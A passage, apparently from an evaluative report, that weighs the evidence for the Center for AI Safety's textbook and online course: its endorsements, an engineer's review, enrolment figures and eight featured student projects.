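The textbook appears to have no independent published review. Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger and the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak endorsed it, but publishers choose endorsements to help sell books. Bengio and Krueger had both signed the 2023 statement, and Bengio supported SB 1047. Barak gave a more qualified endorsement, recommending the book "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments".

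An engineer in the oil and gas industry who took the earlier course reviewed it in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* and especially valued its use of safety engineering. Woodside gave feedback on the review. The course had no governance unit, so the review doesn't show how well CAIS teaches policy.

By June 2025, CAIS had used the textbook to teach more than 500 students in its online course, according to Smith (2025), in *AI Safety & Society Textbook*. This figure does not measure what the students learned. CAIS does not appear to have published results from tests before and after the course, or a survey like the one Woodside carried out in 2022.

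The best available evidence is eight student projects that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) features from its spring and summer 2025 cohorts. Judging by their titles, three are about governance: one on how insiders at AI companies could make AI safer, one on whether China will centralise its computing power, and one on not building human-level AI at all. The other five are about technical research, benchmarks or how AI systems reason. At least a few students could therefore take a policy question further than the chapter does, but CAIS chose these projects as the best, and some of the students may have known the subject before they enrolled.
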